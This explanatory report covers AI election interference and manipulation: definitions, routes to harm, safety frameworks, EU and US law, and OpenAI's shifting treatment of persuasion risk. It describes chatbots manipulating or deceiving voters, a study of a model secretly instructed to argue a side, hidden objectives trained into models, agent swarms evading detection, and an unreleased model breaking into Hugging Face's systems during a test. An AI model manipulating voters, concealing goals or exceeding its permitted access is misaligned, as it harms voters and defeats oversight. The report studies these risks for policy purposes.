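# Election interference and manipulation of public opinion by AI: risk classification, testing before release and monitoring after it

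## What AI election interference involves and how frontier risks are managed

AI election interference is the use of artificial intelligence to change how people vote, whether they vote, or whether they accept the result. The systems used are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with related models that produce images, audio and video. Governments, parties and private groups can use them to write propaganda in many languages, run fake social media accounts, or argue with voters one at a time. The same methods can be used to manipulate public opinion when no election is near.

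The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments by an international panel of experts, documents real attempts to shift political opinions with AI. It finds little systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread, or that it is effective compared with human-written content.

Developers and regulators disagree about how to classify AI election interference. Some class it with biological weapons and cyberattacks, as a severe risk that companies should test for before releasing a model. Others leave it to information-integrity rules: election law, platforms' policies on fake accounts and political advertising, and duties to label AI content. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, doesn't fit neatly into either approach. It lists harmful manipulation among four categories of severe risk, but proposes to handle much of it by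 monitoring after release instead of testing beforehand.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes its definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines persuasion as influence that shapes a person's belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Coercion, by contrast, works through threats or incentives that nobody can refuse. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

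Suppose a town is about to vote on a tax to pay for a new hospital, and a voter asks a chatbot about it. If the chatbot sets out what the tax would cost a household, what the hospital would treat and what opponents of the tax say, and she decides in favour, it has persuaded her rationally. If she has mentioned that her father died waiting for an ambulance, and the chatbot brings up his death each time she mentions the cost, it is manipulating her, even if every sentence is true, because it is using her grief instead of reasons to influence her. If it also tells her that the old hospital will close next month, when no such plan exists, it is deceiving her.

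OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding the actors' identity or intentions. Suppose a construction firm pays a consultancy to open two hundred accounts under invented local names and post in favour of the tax. Even if each post were accurate and well argued, this would be an influence operation, because the residents could not tell who was addressing them. A filter that checks for manipulative sentences could therefore let every post through.

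Philosophers have not settled where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. If manipulation must be hidden, for example, then guilt trips and nagging do not count, because the target almost always notices them. A speaker can also manipulate people with accurate information by choosing what to include. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their own distinction is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames the client's body, and campaign speeches often mix evidence and pressure in a similar way.

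*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action damages the person's interests. Two measurements correspond roughly to these harms. Manipulative propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Persuasive efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change after an interaction, compared with a control group, including changes produced by honest argument.

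For elections, a definition of harmful manipulation has to rest on the method of influence, because nobody has the standing to decide which vote harms the voter. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the work, describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which is clear enough when the choice concerns someone's health. Here the term means influence that changes beliefs or behaviour by getting round a person's reasoning. It is also the name of a risk category in company frameworks and in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU Code), and the definitions there differ.

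### Four routes to harm

Who can prevent or even notice the harm depends on how the AI reaches the voter. It may come through an operator, a business or group that builds a product on someone else's model. It may also come from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used.

| Route | Who controls the model | Who controls distribution | Who could see the harm |
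|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot argues with a voter | Developer and operator | The same companies, through the chat product | Developer or operator, in the conversation logs; the voter, if the tactics are noticeable |
| Someone spreads generated text, images or audio | Developer; the user alone, if the model is open-weight | Social media platforms, messaging services, websites | Developer, for the requests; platforms, for the posts and their audience |
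| AI agents run a network of fake accounts | Developer; the attacker alone, if the model is open-weight | Social media platforms | Platforms, in patterns across many accounts |
| A developer or operator slants its own model | The party responsible for the slant | Usually the same party | Outsiders who compare the model's answers |

El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can adjust its approach to each reply and shift someone's views over a long conversation in steps too small to notice. They also note that humans review, at most, a small fraction of these exchanges. Akbulut and colleagues tested a model with a concealed goal on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who discussed public policy, finance or health with it. The model could change beliefs and behaviour in that setting. The chatbot's developer or operator at least holds a full record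 of what was said, but searching private political conversations intrudes on voters' privacy.

An AI company's logs don't show what happens to output after a user copies it and posts it elsewhere. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, the company could read the requests for social media posts, which then appeared on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The posts promoted the website of a supposed research institute. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on that site, and in a sample of 36, investigators found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. They could establish this only by looking well beyond their own logs. Accounts that likely originated in China also used ChatGPT to write posts for a covert operation, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Such partial use of AI is typical, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our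 models* (2026) describes actors who combine it with other tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it.

AI agents, models that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, could take over some of that distribution work. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to the responses they get, need minimal human oversight, and can operate across several platforms. Older botnets repeated rigid scripts, which made them easier to catch because detection generally relies on finding accounts with suspiciously similar activity. Agents with different slang, different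 avatars and irregular posting times are harder to detect this way.

Schroeder and colleagues stress the danger of false consensus most. People take cues from what their peers appear to think, so a few thousand invented peers may sway them more than a well-written argument. This is mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information networks, finds that the components of such swarms are already emerging, but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It also warns against calling any large volume of AI-written political content a swarm.

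Fake material can also reach voters through chatbots that the propagandists don't run. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit. The articles are probably meant to be collected by software that gathers text for training language models. If the method works, a developer who has done nothing wrong ends up distributing the propaganda in its model's answers.

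A developer or an operator can also slant a model on purpose. This case differs from the others because the party best placed to see the harm is causing it. An operator needs no special skill to do this. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues used a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, to give the model a side to argue for without the participant's knowledge, and a political group could do the same in its own product. Someone working at a developer could also train a hidden objective into the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have done this with simple objectives, but nobody has established how feasible it is in practice.

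### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details vary, but most describe a similar procedure, and biological weapons are the standard example.

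The procedure begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what the AI would add. In biology, the threat model usually describes a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen. The novice needs materials, equipment and laboratory know-how. A chatbot can help with the know-how, for example by explaining why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply the equipment.

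The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI uses three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A Tier 1 model offers little beyond public information and search engines, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a human when connected to laboratory equipment.

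The next step is testing, ideally before release. Some tests are sets of questions. In one study of this kind, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Uplift studies are more direct. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare how well each group performs a task. They cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they substitute harmless work such as culturing low-risk bacteria. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and techniques may later reveal more capability.

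If the model may have reached the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse, and protect the parameters from theft. It then weighs the remaining risk and decides whether to deploy the model. Uncertainty is a reason for caution. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although its tests had not shown definitively that it had. The same approach applies to cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the Astra model met the company's "Critical" threshold and required stronger safeguards.

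Biology suits this procedure because the threat model specifies an actor, a baseline and a result that experts can recognise. But the evidence is mixed. Early uplift studies found small effects or none, while a later one found that AI helped substantially on substitute tasks. The physical obstacles to making a weapon are also still hard to account for.

Manipulation fits less easily into these frameworks. As of December 2025, METR listed it among the risks covered by only two of the twelve, those of Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its main framework that April, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The category returned in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) wrote to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The EU Code names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale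 risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's document has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls the approach "exploratory" and says that many of the risks "are best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring".

### Category, tests and monitoring

OpenAI offers almost no argument for that sentence. Whether it is right turns on three questions.

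AI election interference could be classified as a frontier risk or handled under information-integrity rules. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A campaign that tipped a national election might cause neither and still do more damage than many events that meet this definition. If information-integrity rules are the better fit, much of the work falls to platforms and election authorities, and a capability threshold may be the wrong tool.

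Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it changes volunteers' opinions and how often it uses manipulative tactics. These tests leave out the competing messages that real voters hear, the accounts that spread the material and the cost of reaching voters. They might therefore overstate the danger, or miss an operation whose strength comes from coordination.

Monitoring after release means watching how people use a deployed model and what effects follow. A developer can monitor conversations on its own service, but not those with an open-weight model running on an attacker's computers. A developer that has slanted its own model is also not a reliable source of evidence about it. Because elections have a fixed date, an investigation that exposes an operation a month after polling day may help prevent the next one, but it comes too late to affect votes already cast.

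## What election, platform and AI transparency rules already cover

One argument for keeping AI election interference out of frontier safety frameworks is that other rules already deal with it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework, it pointed instead to its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. Public law adds many more rules. Some bind the company behind the model or product, some bind the platform that carries the message, and some bind the person who speaks.

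### Rules on the model and the product

A developer's usage policy applies first, because customers must accept it before using a commercial model. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, and foreign or domestic election interference. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed it to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A volunteer who wants help with an honest campaign leaflet might therefore break OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's. Violators usually lose their accounts. Each company decides how hard to look for them and can change its policy at any time.

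The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed public law at this stage. Article 5(1)(a) bans outright the sale, supply or use of an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these conditions as a high threshold. The ban does not require proof of intent. It does not cover lawful persuasion, or emotional appeals by a system that is transparent and accurate.

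The chatbot that kept bringing up a voter's father's death to win her support for a hospital tax used a manipulative technique, and she might have voted differently without it. But the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation recognise physical, psychological and financial or economic harm, and a vote cast for bad reasons isn't obviously any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could likewise affect them significantly without causing significant harm in this sense. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete election examples. The ban could most clearly apply to deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered by AI, because deceiving people with an unlabelled one could count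 as a banned practice.

National authorities have been able to fine companies for violating Article 5 since August 2025, but they have focused first on areas other than elections. *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reports that Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections in September 2026 and that telemarketing was among the industries it examined.

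The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that companies may put on the EU market only after a risk assessment. It includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, if voters are directly exposed to the output. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the examples of a chatbot that a party builds to win voters over and a tool that optimises the targeting of political advertisements. It excludes a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver.

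General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a chatbot is not in the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reads the draft as treating a chatbot without such safeguards like a dedicated voter-advice tool, but says the rule is hard to find and its scope unclear. The classification has no immediate legal effect, because the high-risk duties for standalone systems don't start until December 2027.

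Article 50, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* divides the duties between providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use one professionally. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on what it generates. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. National authorities enforce most of these duties, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them for the systems it supervises. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that the article does not restrict what anyone may use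 AI for.

The marking duty is so new that no national election has yet tested it in full. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers that miss the deadline face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

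A voluntary code published in June 2026, separate from the EU Code on general-purpose models, gives companies a recognised way to comply. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies can legally decline to sign, but according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), non-signatories must prove compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

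The two main ways to mark AI-generated content are watermarks and provenance metadata. A watermark is a pattern inside the content itself. In text, it is usually a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers can't see but a detector with the right key can. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file that shows how the file was made and edited. Google uses both its own SynthID watermark and the C2PA industry standard for provenance, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

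Kovalchuk (2026) reports in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that Anthropic began watermarking text worldwide from Claude models released after 2 August, so the European rule also reached users elsewhere. But a mark has to survive copying, editing and reposting, and a screenshot or re-save can be enough to break the record of where the content came from. Anthropic cautions that unmarked content may still be AI-generated. Article 50 of the Act also does not require platforms to check posts for a mark. In July, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

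The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models are the part of the Act that overlaps with frontier safety frameworks. The AI Office gained full powers to enforce them in August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test arose from incidents at AI laboratories.

### Rules on distribution

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess how their services might damage elections, including through fake accounts and automated activity, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*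 (2024), it advises companies on how to apply the duties to elections.

The DSA leaves platforms wide discretion over individual posts. Before the Commission issued its guidelines, researchers followed 48 posts with AI-generated videos that questioned the integrity of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. Meta removed 15, labelled 14 and left the other 19 online, according to GLOBSEC's *Guidelines for Social Media Platforms and Search Engines to Safeguard Elections*. A regulator can ask whether Meta had a sensible system for dealing with such videos, but that takes longer than deciding what to do about one video the week before a vote.

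In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine was for failures of transparency, not for leaving any particular political post online.

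Platforms also have their own rules against networks of fake accounts. Meta uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together to mislead people about who is behind them. This is probably the best-fitting rule for influence operations, since it applies whether the posts are true or false and whether a person or a model wrote them. But platforms choose how much to spend on enforcing it. Democracy Reporting International observes that major platforms scaled back their efforts on authenticity after the 2024 US election, with the largest changes at X. The DSA gives European regulators some leverage over such cutbacks, but the United States has no equivalent law.

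A separate EU regulation has applied to paid political messages since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that names the sponsor and points to information on cost and targeting. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as religion or ethnicity. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising about it. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU. This stops foreign buyers from advertising on their platforms, but it also stops local candidates and does not affect networks of fake accounts that post without buying advertisements.

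### Rules on the speaker

Election law applies to the people who deliver or pay for a message, and it works best against those the authorities can identify and penalize. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, an American political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

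US federal law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections and requires many agents of foreign governments to register, but these rules are hard to enforce against people in other countries. In July 2024 the Justice Department disrupted a Russian network that used AI software to run fake American profiles on X. The department announced no arrests. It relied on sanctions and money-laundering law to seize two web domains that the operators had used to create accounts, and it depended on X to suspend the accounts.

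More than two dozen US states have passed laws on election deepfakes. Most require a label or prohibit deceptive depictions of candidates in the weeks before a vote, and they typically let candidates or state officials sue the person who spread the material. California went further in 2024, with one law that let anyone who received a deceptive AI-generated election video sue over it and another that required large platforms to remove or label such material.

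Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X joined the litigation. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. He also struck down the law on speakers, which violated the First Amendment because it reached satire and other protected speech when the state had narrower options. Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime, survived an early challenge in January 2025 on procedural grounds, and the judge in that case did not rule on whether it was constitutional.

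### One campaign traced through the rules

Suppose a foreign government wants a party in a small EU member state to lose an election because the party supports sanctions. The government hires a consultancy outside the EU, which subscribes to a commercial language model and creates 500 social media accounts under invented local names.

| Step | Rules that apply | What they achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The consultancy asks the model for 500 life stories and thousands of posts | The developer's usage policy | The developer can close the account if it recognises the purpose. The AI Act does not treat a drafting tool as high-risk. |
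| The model returns the text | Article 50: the provider must mark it | The mark may help an investigator. Rewriting or translating the text can weaken it. |
| The accounts publish the posts | Platform rules on fake accounts; the DSA, on very large platforms; Article 50: the deployer must label the text | The platform can remove the network. The duty to label falls on the consultancy, which has every reason to ignore it. |
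| The accounts argue with voters in private messages | Article 50: people must know they are talking to an AI; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Both duties fall mainly on whoever built the automated accounts, again the consultancy. |
| The consultancy pays to promote its best posts | The political advertising regulation | A foreign sponsor may not do this close to the vote. The consultancy can use a local front or disguise the advertisement. |
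| Investigators identify the consultancy | National election and foreign-interference law | Prosecutors need a suspect or assets within reach. |

The AI Act formally covers the consultancy, even though it is abroad, because people in the EU receive the system's output. But Kovalchuk argues that in practice the Act cannot directly deter foreign states and can only constrain the commercial tools and channels they use. The duty to tell a voter that she is interacting with an AI may also not apply if an employee reads each private message and pastes in the model's reply by hand, because she is then arguably not interacting "directly" with the AI.

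That leaves the developer and the platform as the only parties likely to stop the campaign while it is running. Each would have to notice how someone is using its service, which is a reason for monitoring after release. If the consultancy uses an open-weight model instead, only the platform is left.

None of these information-integrity rules requires anyone to measure, before release, how well a model manipulates people. They also do little about persuasion without fake accounts. A chatbot that tells a voter it is an AI meets its Article 50 disclosure duty, even if its operator has secretly instructed it to argue for one side. The political advertising rules might require a party to declare that it sponsors such a chatbot, but the conversations are private, so rivals and journalists have nothing to check. A chatbot that makes only true statements but leaves out the other side is even harder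 to regulate, because human campaigners legally do the same thing.

### The free-speech objection

Stricter rules could narrow these gaps, but critics object that governments, or companies afraid of them, would then decide which political arguments voters may hear. The European Conservative's *European Commission Publishes Social Media Guidelines To Tackle 'Disinformation'* (2024) makes this case against the DSA. It says the law forces platforms to remove harmful content, especially misinformation, and treats the investigations of X as a sign of growing authoritarianism. This overstates the law. The DSA has procedures for illegal content, but for lawful falsehoods it requires platforms to manage risk, and the European Commission tells them to give particular consideration to freedom of expression when they do so. Still, a platform that could lose 6% of its turnover has a reason to remove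 too much. Users can appeal, but winning an appeal after the election is of little use to a campaigner.

American law strengthens the objection. The Supreme Court has held that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false (*United States v. Alvarez*, 2012). It overturned a fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax (*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, 1995), and it has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail (*Lamont v. Postmaster General*, 1965). A general ban on false, anonymous or foreign political speech would therefore fail, and a ban on AI-written speech would probably face similar constitutional problems.

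The best response is to regulate conduct. A platform can remove 500 accounts because one organisation runs them all under false names, without judging whether their posts are true. Governments can restrict foreign money on the same principle. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending for or against candidates, and the Supreme Court affirmed. But the court read the ban as leaving foreigners free to argue about issues. In a similar campaign aimed at Americans, accounts that attacked sanctions without mentioning a candidate could fall outside the ban.

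According to *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, a chapter in an open legal textbook, European human rights law gives states wide latitude over electoral legislation and requires them to open the media to different viewpoints while keeping the press free of censorship.

Regulating conduct does much less for a private conversation, where the chatbot may have already disclosed that it is an AI and only what it says is left to regulate. A legal limit on one-sided argument would require an official to decide what a balanced answer on sanctions or a hospital tax looks like. Testing a model for manipulation before release avoids part of this problem, because testing doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The problem returns when a developer acts on the results, because a model trained to avoid political argument will also refuse voters who want an honest one.

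## Whether manipulation belongs among catastrophic AI risks

OpenAI has changed its position on whether manipulation belongs among catastrophic AI risks twice since 2023. Its decisions are a useful test case because the company has published the criteria a risk must meet before its main safety framework covers it, so outsiders can check whether voter manipulation really fails to meet them.

### OpenAI's decisions from 2023 to 2026

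In December 2023 OpenAI published a "beta" version of that document, the Preparedness Framework. It tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated models in each category from low to critical. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could create content that convinced almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes that definition and describes the rating below it, high, as roughly a "country-wide change agent" level of skill. OpenAI promised not to release a model while it remained high in any category, and not to keep training one that remained critical.

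In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI research). It also created a lesser class of "Research Categories" for risks that do not yet qualify but deserve more work, and included nuclear weapons but not persuasion.

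OpenAI explained the removal in one paragraph. It cited its usage rules and its investigations of misuse, said it was still studying how persuasive its models are, and argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned that it sits on the steering committee of C2PA, the provenance standard, and supports state bills on content provenance in Florida and California. It then said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criteria they failed to meet.

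The label matters because OpenAI tests every frontier model in the tracked categories before release, and holds back any that reaches the "High" threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. It also used to test for persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company said it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they might help swing elections or create highly effective propaganda. Under this framework, no level of persuasiveness would delay a later model's release.

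The *Frontier Governance Framework* restored persuasion as a risk in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation". This was probably because of the EU Code, which lists manipulation as a risk, while California's frontier AI law does not. The Code's position was uncertain for a while. Goldman and Kahn reported that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had turned mandatory testing for threats to democracy into a voluntary consideration.

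OpenAI defines the category as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. In this document, which it wrote for regulators, OpenAI now treats manipulation as a severe risk, but it estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. Manipulation is still missing from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI has kept and describes as its own approach to "the most serious risks from advanced AI systems".

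That could change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two developments behind its new safety measures, neither of them related to persuasion. An unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The other changes announced that day, listed in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, concern alignment, security and monitoring during development.

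OpenAI does not seem to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework yet. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework, still in progress, to codify how the company documents the safety of training runs. The posts on its *Safety* news page in the five weeks to 10 November include no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a week later, uses the same three tracked categories as in April 2025 and does not rate persuasion. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical capabilities and, for Astra alone, High for self-improvement.

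A dispute over staffing suggests the same thing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and self-improvement, but mentioned nobody for manipulation. The omission is weak evidence about the company's overall effort, because it also has investigators who pursue influence operations. But their job is to find existing campaigns rather than to work out how bad future ones could be.

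Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the 2025 removal. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other research centres, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children and people with little understanding of AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

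Etzioni offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives, and harm to individual children, however serious, is not the kind of harm that the framework exists to prevent. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised a worry that is harder to answer, that companies would lower the priority of particular risks just as their systems began to approach them. OpenAI introduced its five criteria and removed persuasion in the same document, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria led to the removal or the other way round.

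### Plausible, measurable and net new

OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI developed these five criteria partly from Meta's framework.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to meet. OpenAI requires only that someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. A group could use a model to argue with undecided voters, or to convince its opponent's supporters that voting is pointless, in a place where the result is close. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000, and with it the US presidency, so a campaign would not always need to change many minds. Manipulation therefore meets the criterion, which doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. Every step is uncertain, from reaching those voters to outweighing everything else they hear, and that is a good reason to think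 the harm unlikely in any given election.

Measurability is harder to establish. OpenAI requires tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the removal on this point. Speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, the researcher said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a more "amorphous and ambivalent" risk than weapons or cyberattacks.

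The ability to change minds is often useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for instance, found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that scores high on a persuasion test could be good at teaching or at propaganda. The score also doesn't measure how propaganda would reach an audience, so it may not predict harm to an election very well.

But a developer can reduce the vagueness by measuring how often a model tries to manipulate people as well as how well it persuades them. Tests for biological weapons are also indirect, since they rely on harmless substitute tasks.

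OpenAI created the Research Categories partly for capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". It put nuclear weapons there even though, by its own account, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. If persuasion is too vague to test, that is a reason to make it a Research Category and doesn't explain why OpenAI left it out of both classes.

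OpenAI defines a risk as "net new" if the outcome was out of reach with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By this definition, manipulation by small groups can be a net new risk, even though governments ran covert propaganda long before language models existed and troll farms staffed by people were already well known by 2021.

A firm that runs 500 fake accounts, each holding 40 private conversations with voters a day, would have to manage 20,000 conversations daily. If one employee can manage 50 a day, the firm needs 400 employees who write the local language well. With a capable model, it might need five or ten people. A large state could have paid the 400 in 2021, so the model only lowers its costs, but it lets a small consultancy or an extremist group run a campaign that it couldn't have run before.

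However, the definition refers to an outcome, and the firm could hold 20,000 conversations without producing one. If voters ignore the messages, or a platform removes the accounts in the first week, the effort fails even if it cost less than earlier methods. Whether manipulation is net new therefore depends on how much such conversations change votes, which has to be measured with experiments and campaign data.

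### Deaths, dollars and a stolen election

OpenAI uses two different thresholds for severity. In the *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. These lower figures match those in California's law, which was written with weapons, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI in mind. The category of harmful manipulation comes from Europe, and OpenAI has paired it with a threshold designed for other risks.

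Election manipulation fits badly with a threshold of $1 billion in property damage from a "single incident". Suppose a three-month covert AI campaign changes the result of a national election, and the new government leaves a trade agreement, which costs the economy $3 billion a year. The losses pass $1 billion after four months, but they are not property damage, and three months of posts and conversations are hardly a "single incident". The government, not the model, also made the decision that caused the losses.

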